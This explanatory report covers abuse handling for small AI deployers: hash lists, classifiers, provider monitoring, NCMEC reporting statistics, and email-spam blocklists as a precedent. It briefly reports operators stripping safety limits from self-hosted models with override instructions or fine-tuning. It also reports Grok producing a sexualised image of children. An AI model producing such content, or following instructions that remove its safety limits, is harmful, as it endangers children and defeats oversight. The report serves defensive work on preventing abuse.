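# Safety tools for small AI deployers that have no trust-and-safety team

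## Who are the small deployers, and what does handling abuse involve?

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for an online service and finding, reviewing and acting on breaches of them. It includes content moderation, policy writing and investigations. For most of its history, this work was reactive. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user flagged something or a legal request arrived, and the company took the material down after the harm had happened.

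A deployer is any organisation or person that offers an AI model to users, whether or not it trained the model. Companies that offer models to the public have the same work to do in handling abuse, whatever their size. The largest have dedicated teams for fraud, security and abuse. A small deployer has no staff, or almost none, whose job is handling abuse, but it can still have a large audience, since three people can run an app with a very large number of users. Even where a smaller company does employ someone for this work, that person may handle both investigations and intelligence gathering across several types of abuse, according to *Teams and Roles*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

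Shared tools could fill part of the gap. They include databases of fingerprints of known abuse material, free models that score new material, free software for reviewing it, and channels through which companies warn one another about abusive users. How much a deployer can use them depends a good deal on which parts of its service it controls.

### Three kinds of deployer

Many deployers build an app on a model hosted by another company. For example, a company makes a tutoring site or a companion chatbot, passes each user's message to an upstream provider such as OpenAI, and pays by use. The company controls its sign-up page, its standing instructions to the model, what users may upload and whom it bans. The upstream provider controls the model, and can monitor usage for abuse and terminate access. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group,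 contrasts this with the position of people who run models themselves.

Nobody appears to have published a sound count of these apps. The closest figure is from October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 4 million developers had built with OpenAI, as reported in WERSM's *ChatGPT Hits 800 Million Weekly Active Users*. Some of those developers presumably never released anything, and several may work on the same app. The 2 million businesses in the headline of TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* are no better as an estimate, because a business customer may use a model only internally.

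Other deployers, both companies and hobbyists, run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use without its maker's involvement. They control the model, its instructions, the filters around it and the logs, and no upstream provider monitors how they use it. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers running standard instructions that explicitly remove the model's safety limits.

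Here a dated figure does exist, though for one program only. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet almost every day for a year for servers running Ollama, a popular tool for self-hosting language models. They found 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. Over the whole year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them for a single day. (SentinelLABS, working with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days.)

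The daily figure of 16,059 has errors in both directions as an estimate of how many people deploy open-weight models. Some of the owners it counts may not know that strangers can use their model, because Ollama has no built-in login and a common way of installing it opens it to outside connections. The scan also misses anyone who keeps the model behind a website, as a company serving the public normally would, and anyone who uses different software. The figure is best read as evidence that unsupervised public access to open-weight models is common and persistent.

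A site can also host what other people have made, such as models for download or the images and text that models produce. The site controls what stays up and who may post, but it can't control copies of a model that people have already downloaded, even if it takes the file down. There seems to be no count of these sites, only of what the big ones hold. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a very large model-hosting site, reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report by the news site The AI Wire, gives 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026. It reports that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most of the material a host would have to check is hardly used.

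The categories overlap. A site that lets visitors try the models it hosts is also running them, so it has both sets of problems.

### What abuse do they meet, and where does it come in?

In an AI service, abuse can show up in the files users upload, the prompts they write, and the model's output. The table lists typical forms.

| Abuse | In uploads | In prompts | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
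| Sexual images of children | Existing abuse images; ordinary photos of a child, for altering | Requests to create or alter such images, or for grooming scripts | New images; text that sexualises a child or helps an abuser |
| Sexual images of real adults | Photos of someone who has not consented | Requests to undress the person or add them to a sexual scene | The fake image |
| Fraud | Voice recordings to clone | Requests for persuasive messages or a false persona | Scripts, cloned voices, false evidence |
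| Harassment | A target's photos or private details | Requests for threats or insults | Abusive text and images |
| Extremist material | Existing propaganda | Requests for new propaganda | The new propaganda |
| Users in crisis | Seldom | A user's mention of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder | Replies that encourage the harm or miss the signs |

The law is clearest on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated material. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2023 count that found it illegal in all but ten countries, though countries define it differently. Keeping children off a service doesn't remove the problem, because adults can still generate CSAM there or write grooming messages to send elsewhere. Potapov, in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, calls this the most consistent blind spot among AI founders. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance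 against online child sexual exploitation, and the article is partly an invitation to join. It supports the claim that these abuses happen, but it gives no rates, so it offers little evidence of how often a given small deployer will encounter them.

Some abuse is hard to detect at any single point. A holiday photo of a child is harmless on its own, and "make the clothes disappear" could be a request about a shop window. The offence is in combining them, so a deployer that checks files and prompts separately could pass both. Fraud can also be hard to detect, because a script for sextortion (threatening to release sexual images unless the victim pays or complies) can be polite, well written and free of explicit content, and the harm happens on another service. Potapov also describes chains in which a text tool supplies the script, a voice tool the impersonation and an image tool the false evidence,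 and no single company sees the whole chain.

Deployers need to check outputs separately because a model can produce harmful content even when no user is trying to make it. An image model may return a sexual picture of someone who looks very young when the prompt never mentioned age. Companion chatbots, which remember their users and build rapport with them, can come to validate harmful behaviour over many conversations. A user in crisis needs a better reply and a route to help. They aren't an offender, and banning their account would probably make things worse.

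An upload to a hosting site may itself be a model, a problem the table leaves out. People fine-tune open-weight models (train them further on chosen examples) specifically to generate abuse images, and some sell these models openly. A file of model parameters contains no pictures, so a tool that checks pictures won't flag it.

### The terms used for detection tools

A hash list is a shared database of fingerprints of material already judged abusive. Software computes the fingerprint of a new file and looks for it in the list. For images and video, the fingerprint is usually a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Barring error, a match means that a person has already reviewed the picture and judged it abusive, so a hash list can't identify a newly generated picture.

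A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule, and it can sometimes catch content never seen before. A classifier that screens the prompts sent to an AI model, or its replies, is called a guard model. Which tool is useful depends on the abuse. According to Kelley and colleagues, services rely on hashes for known CSAM and for violent extremist material, where the same files recur. Harassment and scams vary too much in wording and form for hashes to work, so services mostly use classifiers for them, many built for one platform. A small deployer can borrow a list of known files more easily than a classifier tuned to a different service.

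Somebody has to choose a classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags an item. In an invented example, an image app handles 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are abusive. The base rate (the share of all items that are abusive) is 0.1%. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 8 of the 10 abusive images, so its recall (the share of abusive items that it flags) is 80%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless images, or about 100. Of the about 108 flagged images, 8 are abusive, so precision (the share of flagged items that are abusive) is about 7%.

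Raising the threshold shortens the queue but lowers recall. For example, if the classifier now flags 5 of the 10 abusive images and only 15 harmless ones, precision rises to 25% and recall falls to 50%.

Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the tool. If the original classifier runs at its original threshold on a service where 100 of the 10,000 images are abusive, it flags 80 of them along with 99 harmless ones, so its precision is about 45%. A small deployer can therefore learn rather little from a developer's published precision figure unless its own service has a similar base rate, which it may have no way of knowing.

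At a minute each, 108 flagged images come to nearly two hours of looking every day.

### One flagged image, from detection to enforcement

*Stop Reinventing in Isolation* divides the work of handling abuse into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. Blaede and Bertucio gave this 2026 conference talk for ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free trust-and-safety software. Suppose a user of a small company's photo-editing app uploads a picture that isn't on any hash list, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.91 for possible CSAM, above the company's threshold of 0.8.

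This step is detection, and software does nearly all of it. A person still has to install the tool, connect it to both uploads and outputs, choose the threshold and decide whether the app holds back a flagged picture in the meantime. If the company only installs and connects the tool, it records a score of 0.91 in a log that nobody reads, and the user carries on.

Investigation means looking beyond the one picture for a pattern, such as what else the account has uploaded, what its owner asked the app to do with the files, and whether other accounts share its internet address. In *How do Tech Companies Work*, a set of Stanford course slides, Stamos has investigators ask who the users are, what they intend and what networks they belong to. The company needs records of accounts, prompts and addresses, and someone who knows how to search them. A rules engine, software that automates the handling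 of suspect content or behaviour, can apply the findings to later cases, for instance by holding every upload from an address that has already produced three flagged accounts. A company whose app requires no accounts and keeps no logs can't do much of this, whatever software it has.

In review, a person looks at the picture and applies a written rule, because a score of 0.91 doesn't show whether it is abuse, a parent's bath-time photo, a medical image or an adult who looks young. A close match to material that the company has already removed may not need review. TSPA's *Common Automation Models* describes systems that either delete such matches automatically or send them to a person for confirmation. The reviewer works in a review console, a screen that presents flagged items for a decision. The work does psychological damage, so ROOST's planned consoles include features to reduce the burden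 on moderators, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. At a small deployer, the reviewer is likely to be whoever is available, perhaps a founder or an engineer, with no training and no colleague to take the next shift.

If the reviewer decides that the picture is CSAM, enforcement involves removing it, closing the account, dealing with any linked accounts and reporting to the authorities. In the United States, the report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. Software can delete a file and fill in parts of a form, but a person has to know when the law requires a report and take responsibility for its contents. Potapov advises companies to settle this and contact the reporting body before their first case.

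The company also needs a record of what it did. Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) lists case-management systems, which track the actions taken on each detected item, among the basic tools, along with rules engines and review consoles. In the spoken version of the talk, ROOST's Bertucio added appeals and audit logs, which some jurisdictions may require and which let a team review its decisions and find the bad ones. If the picture turns out to be a bath-time photo, the parent will want the account back, and in a company with one reviewer, the appeal goes to the person who closed it.

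## What do small deployers do about abuse now?

A small company that builds its app on a hosted model gets some abuse handling from the model's provider, while one that runs the model itself starts with much less. It is hard to find out how much either kind of company adds, because researchers have mostly studied companies with dedicated trust-and-safety staff.

### What comes with a hosted model

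Upstream providers train their models to refuse certain requests, so apps built on them get those refusals without any work by the deployer. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, the company trains its Claude models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors. Claude also doesn't produce photorealistic images or video, so a companion app that uses only Claude avoids most of the problems of image apps.

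Small deployers are also bound by their model provider's terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. Deployers of any size have to comply, and Anthropic holds them responsible for adding safeguards that suit their products. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* likewise makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

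Providers also monitor the requests they receive. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how software sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

Suppose a tutoring site has 5,000 students, and one of them keeps asking how to culture a dangerous pathogen. All the site's requests reach OpenAI under one account, so OpenAI could block the whole account, and the other 4,999 students would lose their tutor too. The site can avoid this by attaching a safety identifier (a scrambled code that stands for a single user) to each request. OpenAI can then block only the student who sent the pathogen questions.

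OpenAI and Anthropic recommend such identifiers, but neither generally requires them. Sending them takes little effort, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes them on to several providers. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily suspend a whole organisation that hasn't supplied them.

OpenAI can't currently reverse a block on an individual user, so a wrongly blocked student may stay blocked even if the site accepts their appeal. A student blocked for actual abuse can also open a new account unless the site has some way to prevent it.

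This procedure also covers only some kinds of abuse. OpenAI's current criteria for blocking individual users concern suspicious biological and chemical activity, so a user writing romance-scam messages may never trigger them. For child abuse, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) records OpenAI's statement that it bans developers after repeated violations. Anthropic monitors traffic for any breach of its policy and reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC. It can throttle, suspend or end a deployer's access.

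The threat of suspension probably does more than the written terms to make a small company police its users, since an app that loses its model stops working. But the threat only deters abuse that the provider can see. The provider doesn't see messages between users, files that never reach the model, or sign-up details that might show five accounts belong to one person. Screening of uploads can also depend on how they arrive. Anthropic checked files uploaded to its own services against known abuse images and reported 859 to NCMEC in the year to March 2025, while its third-party partners kept their own screening.

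In its checklist, OpenAI asks deployers to write rules, give users a way to report abuse, link every upload to a user, match images against known CSAM, register with NCMEC, and decide in advance who reviews reports and who may ban accounts. OpenAI says explicitly that a company can start without a large team, but it also asks that user complaints go to a queue that someone monitors.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* has a similar list, which runs from stored request IDs and user accounts to an internal human review system. Anthropic also offers extra safety filters for free, but deployers have to ask for them. A founder who never reads the documentation gets the trained refusals, monitoring and risk of suspension, but not the filters or identifiers.

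### What changes with an open-weight model

The tutoring site might move to an open-weight model on its own server, perhaps to save money or keep students' messages private. The model would come with its trained refusals, but anyone who has the model file can remove them with further training or write instructions to override them, as some server owners in the SentinelLABS study did. The licence may still forbid abuse, but its author cannot see how anyone uses the model. There would also be no upstream provider to suspend the site's account or receive safety identifiers.

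Mistral AI, a French developer, offers both hosted and open models. It told Portnoff and Simpson that it screens prompts and images sent to its hosted models with software it built, and closes the accounts of users who try to generate CSAM. For its open models, it relies on people reporting problems. It had no measures to prevent or deter someone running an open model from requesting CSAM.

A deployer using an open-weight model can rebuild much of this itself by adding a guard model, keeping logs and banning users. If it does nothing, it may not hear about abuse until a victim or the police get in touch, whereas the provider of a hosted model would still monitor part of its traffic and eventually email it.

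### What companies say they do

The most detailed account of practice at smaller AI companies comes from the same report by Portnoff and Simpson. They work for Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, and they surveyed companies that had signed voluntary child-safety principles. Most of the eleven signatories were very large, such as Google and Microsoft, but two of the others are closer to small deployers. Invoke offered an image generator both as a hosted service and as free software, and Civitai hosts image models made by its users and lets visitors run them.

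| | Invoke, hosted service | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Software flags abusive requests; staff look at the results daily | Software flags abusive requests; staff review them |
| Uploaded images | No check for known CSAM | Commercial and in-house classifiers; no match against outside lists of known CSAM |
| Generated images | No check | In-house classifier, then staff review |
| Abusive prompts flagged | 3,302 | 338,292 |
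| Reports to NCMEC from checks on prompts and generated images | 3,302 | 191 |

The companies supplied these answers themselves, and Thorn didn't audit them. Both companies mention moderation staff, so neither is a small deployer in the strict sense. A company without such staff probably does less.

The last two rows of the table show that the number of reports is a poor measure of the amount of abuse. Invoke sent 17 times as many reports as Civitai, but it sent NCMEC one for every prompt it flagged, using software that it says errs towards false alarms. Civitai had more than 300,000 flagged prompts and sent 191 reports, all for generated images that a reviewer had confirmed as abusive.

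Both companies' evidence that their tools work is weaker than it looks. Invoke said it hadn't found a case in which its software missed an abusive prompt, but it had few ways of finding one because it didn't check the images that came out. Civitai said its in-house classifier was 75% to 80% accurate, which doesn't show how much of the abuse it catches (recall) or how many of its flags are correct (precision). A tool that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate on a service where one image in a thousand is abusive.

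The company behind Invoke has less control over the free version, which people run on their own machines. This version blocks models that Thorn has listed as built to make CSAM, but it doesn't act on abusive prompts, and the company receives no usage data from it. The company told Thorn that people used the software in ways it couldn't fully control.

The UK government's study of safety tools is often not relevant to companies that are actually small, because it counts a company as small if fewer than 200 people, including contractors, work on trust and safety there. For the study, *Technology and Trust and Safety*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the consultancy Deloitte identified 74 suitable companies and approached those it had contacts for. It reached and interviewed 26 heads of trust and safety, 14 of them from companies counted as small.

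Of those 14, 58% (about eight companies) bought outside tools or worked with a vendor to adapt them, and the rest preferred to build their own. Five of the six largest companies built their own. This is some evidence that companies with fewer people turn to outside tools. However, the smallest team in the study had 10 people, and most of the small and medium companies spent $1 million to $5 million a year on this work. A three-person company can't spend that much, and it may not have an engineer available to install even a free tool.

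The interviews are more useful for explaining why trust and safety work is underfunded even at companies that have money. Almost all the teams found it hard to show a financial return on their work, and one leader said that colleagues saw trust and safety as a cost to keep down. A founder deciding whether to spend a week on abuse handling or on a new feature has the same problem, and has nobody whose job is to argue for abuse handling.

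Stanford researchers asked more directly about AI-generated abuse images. For *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), they interviewed 52 people, mostly in the United States, between June 2024 and February 2025. Only eight worked for online platforms, including AI companies, and three worked for NCMEC. The team found most interviewees through existing contacts, which probably favours companies that take the problem seriously.

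Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that mainstream platforms reported the CSAM they discovered, but didn't systematically try to determine whether it was AI-generated or tell NCMEC when it was. Their frontline staff thought AI-generated material was still rare on their services. Legal risk also deterred model developers from testing whether their models could produce CSAM. It probably deters small deployers too, since few have a lawyer to ask.

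Small companies also can't copy much from established products. Researchers at the University of Chicago read the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools and over a thousand Reddit posts about the tools' moderation. Most policies listed what users may not do, but few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

### What reports to NCMEC can and can't show

Surveys include few small deployers, and reporting data is a limited substitute because a few companies file most reports. NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Eight companies filed about 17 million of them, or 81%, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Meta alone filed nearly 11 million.

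NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 2,000 companies had registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025. The other 1,700 or so may have had nothing to report, had no way of finding it, or found it and not reported it. US law requires a report only once a company knows of the material, so a company that never looks can honestly file none. The figures also leave out deployers that never registered, which presumably include many small ones.

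By the end of 2025, only 78 companies were taking NCMEC's own hash list, which also suggests that many companies don't look for abuse. Some of the others may get a list elsewhere, for example through a vendor.

More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies that had filed at least 100 reports and left out that information more than half the time. They include Invoke and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Invoke's inclusion is consistent with its practice of reporting every flagged prompt.

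However, Amazon AI Services, Zoom and Elon Musk's xAI are on the same list. The Washington Times reports that in 2025 only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included a location, and that investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports because they lacked information. Large companies with money and staff also file reports that the police can't use, so poor reporting by a small deployer isn't good evidence that it lacks resources. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, which suggests that the problem was at least partly one of priorities.

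### The "Generative AI" box

Figures for AI-related reports need even more care. The CyberTipline form has a box marked "Generative AI", and NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI-generated abuse images increased twentyfold.

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher behind the interview study, warned against that reading in January 2026. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick the box for different reasons. A user may have generated a new abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing image along with a prompt. Or the company may have found old abuse images in data it was about to train a model on. Readers of the report can't tell which unless the company explains itself in a free-text field.

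Amazon's reports show how badly this can mislead. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images. Six months later, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material. The company had been comparing its training data with fingerprints of known CSAM and reporting every match.

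Many of the matches were probably also wrong. Amazon said it deliberately set a threshold that produced a high percentage of false positives, to avoid missing anything. The reports didn't include the file or its fingerprint, and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that the police could act on none of those filed in 2025. A platform employee in the Stanford interviews said that "all companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something."

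For the whole of 2025, Amazon accounts for 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the remaining 400,000 or so as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Use of AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ |
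| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| Not enough information to tell | 200,000+ |

About half of what is left after removing Amazon can't be classified. The size of that group is also unsettled, since NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) put it at 133,000.

Pfefferkorn concluded from the Amazon story that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM. That is accurate for the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it, but it looks too reassuring given the 145,000 reports of people using AI tools on abuse files, a breakdown that NCMEC published only after the letter. Some of those people may well have been making new images of real victims.

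Counts by people who look at the files avoid the problem with the box. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files marked just over 11,000. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) includes a count of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts assessed as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. These were still a small part of the foundation's work.

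In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Pfefferkorn gives better reasons than carelessness by the companies for the gap between 158,000 and 11,000. Ticking the box is optional, and a moderator deciding whether to tick it has to study a horrifying image for longer. A wrong tick could lead the police to put aside a picture of a real child who needs rescue. One company that did label its files still made the decision by hand. Pfefferkorn argues that a small platform that files a handful of reports a year and does everything manually may have no good reason to install special software for it.

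None of these counts shows which service made an image. An image made on a personal computer with an open-weight model is counted only when it turns up elsewhere, such as on a social network, which then files the report. Small deployers could therefore file few reports even if their tools were heavily abused.

### Lack of means and lack of will

Shared tools can help deployers that would handle abuse if they could, but do little for those that don't want to. Their usefulness therefore depends on how many small deployers belong to each group.

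Some small deployers clearly lack the will to prevent abuse. Makers of "nudify" apps design them so that users with no technical skill can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Pfefferkorn notes in the policy brief that these apps don't consistently forbid pictures of children, either in their terms or in practice. Their makers may be just as short of staff as the tutoring site, but a free classifier that blocked sexual images of real people would block their product. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* raises the possibility that AI coding tools will make abusive sites and apps easier to build and keep running, which would increase the number of deployers unwilling to prevent abuse.

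Other companies have shown some willingness to act but lacked access to shared tools. At the time of Thorn's survey, Civitai was seeking a licence for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprinting software, which would have let it use NCMEC's list. In the meantime, it kept its own list of images it had removed. A company in that position would presumably use a shared tool if it could get one.

Resources are not enough to prevent abuse or ensure useful reporting. xAI is one of the better-funded AI companies, yet its Grok chatbot produced a sexualised image of two young girls in December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reproduces an apology that Grok's account posted in response to a user's prompt. Amazon could have afforded to explain its million reports, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, "They choose not to give detail."

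A safeguard may also be missing because nobody thought it necessary. Invoke told Thorn that it hadn't expected people to try to make abuse images so often on a commercial service. A company that had never looked at its prompts would still not expect it. This resembles a lack of means, because the company might act once it knew. But a free tool won't reach a founder who doesn't think there is anything to detect, while a warning email from an upstream provider might.

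It is plausible that most small deployers are willing to deal with abuse and lack only the means, but the evidence is weak. The companies in Thorn's sample had volunteered for a child-safety scheme. The British study interviewed people whose employers already paid them to handle abuse, and the Stanford team relied largely on people it knew. All three samples lean towards willing deployers, and none includes a meaningful number with no staff for abuse. The evidence establishes that both willing and unwilling deployers exist, but not which group is larger.

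Even an accurate count of the small deployers willing to prevent abuse could be misleading, because abuse isn't spread evenly among companies. If 95 of 100 were willing and the other five ran nudify apps, those five could still account for most of the abusive images. Free tools might then improve practice at nearly every company without greatly reducing the total number of abusive images. An upstream provider can cut off a nudify app, but its operator can switch to an open-weight model.

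## How did shared defences against email spam reach small operators?

Email had a similar gap between large and small operators. Anyone can run a mail server, and a school with one part-time administrator gets much the same spam as an internet provider with an abuse team. Since the late 1990s, small operators like this have been able to filter much of that spam using evidence collected by others, usually for free. That makes email the clearest precedent for shared tools that work without dedicated staff.

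### Checking the sender's address

A DNS blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that have sent spam, or that the list's operator thinks shouldn't send mail directly. Mail servers consult it through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers already use to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the procedure. Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to the school's mail server, which uses a list published at bad.example.com.

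1. The server reverses the four parts of the address and adds the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It asks the DNS for that name, just as it would for a website.
3. If the address is on the list, the reply is usually 127.0.0.2, a dummy value that only means "listed". If it isn't, the reply is that no such name exists.
4. The server refuses the connection, or counts the listing as one piece of evidence against the message. It can also fetch a short text giving the reason for the listing and send that back to the refused sender.

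The server can do all this before it accepts the message. It also stores each reply temporarily, so a burst of mail from one address needs only one query.

### Comparing copies of a message

An address list misses a spammer who has just moved to a new address. Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses (DCC) check the message instead. Both reduce it to fingerprints designed to stay the same despite small changes, such as a different recipient's name in the greeting. DCC uses the fingerprints to count copies of a message, and Razor uses them to collect people's opinions on whether it is spam.

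Say a spammer sends one advertisement to 40,000 people at 900 organisations. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses* (DCC), each organisation's mail server sends fingerprints of the message to a DCC server, which returns the number of recipients reported so far. The first few organisations get low totals and deliver the message. Later ones get totals in the thousands, and their servers can reject the message if the total is above the threshold the organisation has set. DCC servers share the fingerprints of bulk mail with one another, so a school that received three copies can benefit from reports of the other 39,997.

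A high count shows only that a message went to many people. It doesn't distinguish a newsletter that thousands of parents signed up for from an advertisement for fake watches. Someone at each organisation therefore has to keep updating a list of the bulk mail its users want.

Razor deals with this by having people judge whether a message is spam. Its creator explained the system in *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005). Users log in and report messages as spam, or revoke reports they think are wrong. Each fingerprint gets a confidence value between -100 (legitimate) and 100 (spam), which depends on how many trusted users reported it and how trusted those users are. New users gain trust by agreeing with users who are already trusted, and lose it by disagreeing with the consensus. A spammer who wants to clear their own advertisement must therefore first spend time correctly reporting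 other people's spam.

Prakash said the free Razor software was around 90% accurate, and that two commercial products using the same reports were 98% accurate or better. He had co-founded the company that sold those products, and he didn't explain where the 90% figure came from.

### Adding up the evidence

SpamAssassin, a free filter from the Apache Software Foundation, combines these sources. Each rule that matches a message adds or subtracts points, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. The message below matches four rules, and the points shown come from the project's published score file.

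| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The sender's address is on the SpamCop blocklist | 1.347 |
| The message links to a site on the URIBL blocklist | 1.700 |
| Razor recognises the message as spam | 0.922 |
| DCC has counted many copies | 1.100 |
| Total | 5.069 |

If no other rule changes the score much, the message is just over the threshold. None of the four rules would have put it there alone, so a wrong entry on SpamCop's list does limited damage to a sender whose mail is otherwise unremarkable. Without Razor and DCC, the total would be 3.047 and the message would reach the inbox.

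The SpamAssassin project set many of its scores by running the rules over collections of mail that people had sorted into spam and genuine messages. It aimed to mislabel about one in 2,500 genuine messages as spam. At that rate, an office that gets 100 genuine messages a day would have one mislabelled about every 25 days, if its mail resembles the test collection. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls the default threshold "quite aggressive" and better suited to a single user than to an internet provider.

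### Why operators without staff could use them

Small operators usually paid nothing. The free limits vary a lot but have been high enough for a school or a small office. Besides DCC, services with free limits include Spamhaus, which runs several widely used blocklists; SURBL, which lists websites that appear in spam; and Rspamd, another free filter with its own shared data.

| Service | Who can use it free |
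|---|---|
| DCC's public servers | Mail systems handling fewer than 100,000 messages a day |
| SURBL | Organisations with fewer than 1,000 users or 250,000 messages a day |
| Spamhaus's public servers | Small and medium-sized organisations, for low-volume, non-commercial use |
| Rspamd's data feeds | Non-commercial users making fewer than 5,000 queries a day |

Spamhaus and SURBL charge heavier users, and the free limits can shrink. An earlier version of Rspamd's policy allowed 100,000 queries a day. Spamhaus Technology's *The Free Data Query Service* once offered free accounts to small businesses, but Spamhaus Technology now restricts them to non-commercial users. A three-person company that builds its service on free lookups could lose them through no fault of its own.

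The simplicity of the query probably mattered as much as the price. Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started the first of these lists in 1997 and distributed it as a feed for network routers, which dropped all traffic from the listed addresses. Levine records that many network managers wanted the list but weren't prepared to use such a feed. Rand and Vixie then made it available through the DNS, and that version quickly became more popular. Both versions used the same list, so this is fairly good evidence that ease of use limited adoption, though the DNS version also let managers block only email.

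Many administrators never had to choose a list. SpamAssassin comes with lists from Spamhaus, SURBL, URIBL, SpamCop and Mailspike already switched on, according to its *DNS Blocklists*. By contrast, Anthropic provides its free extra filters only to developers who ask for them.

The SpamAssassin project controlled which lists were switched on by default, so it could set terms that no single school could have negotiated. A list must be free for most installations and normally allow at least 100,000 queries a day to be switched on by default. Its operator must follow clear rules for adding and removing entries, and must not charge anyone for removal. The policy also bars lists that deliberately return false answers to heavy users, and the project switched off DNSWL, a list of reputable senders, for doing so.

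Razor and DCC have never met the conditions for default use, because an administrator has to install and configure extra software. Including a tool in other people's software can also cause problems. Rhyolite Software complains in its *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions* that, as far as it knew in 2009, the ready-made DCC packages from Linux distributors all used code from 2005. The old versions detected less bulk mail and sometimes sent so many requests that the public servers blocked them. An operator who relied on such a package might not have noticed, because DCC delivers mail as normal when it can't get an answer.

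Each operator also benefited from its own filtering, so nobody had to persuade administrators to help strangers. The school's teachers see less spam on the first day, even if no other school joins. With DCC, the school helps others without extra effort, because looking up a message also reports that it arrived.

No experiment separates the effects of price, simplicity, defaults and self-interest. There is also no good count of how many unstaffed operators used the tools. The SpamAssassin project says small businesses, non-profits and personal users make up most of its installations. This is the project's own impression, but it fits the way the project wrote its policy.

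Akismet brought a similar arrangement to small websites. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, launched it in 2005 to deal with spam in blog comments, and WordPress, the most popular software for running websites, has long come with the Akismet plugin. Once the site's owner gets a key and activates the plugin, the site sends each new comment to Akismet, along with details such as the commenter's internet address, and Akismet classifies it as spam or not spam. The owner's corrections also go to Akismet and can improve its decisions on other sites. Personal sites can use it free, while commercial sites pay.

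Akismet requires even less of the site owner than SpamAssassin does, because there are no scores or lists to maintain. But Akismet receives the full text of every comment, whereas a blocklist operator sees only which addresses a server looks up. The owner also can't inspect the rules behind Akismet's verdicts. Few people would object to this for public blog comments, but users of a companion chatbot would give up much more privacy if it sent each of their private conversations to an outside company.

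### How much spam did the blocklists catch?

In April 2009, the San Diego Supercomputer Center looked up 104,933 addresses on a large set of blocklists (SDSC, 2009). Spamhaus's combined list, ZEN, contained 86,702 of them, or 83%, and a smaller list called PSBL contained 41%. Most of the lists combined contained 97%, so an operator could match more addresses by using several.

These percentages show the share of addresses listed, not the share of spam caught. The count doesn't separate spammers' addresses from legitimate senders', so some of the 97% may be wrong listings. ZEN also includes the Policy Block List, which covers home and customer connections that shouldn't normally send mail directly, whether or not they have ever sent spam. Of ZEN's 86,702 matches, 49,113 were on the Policy Block List.

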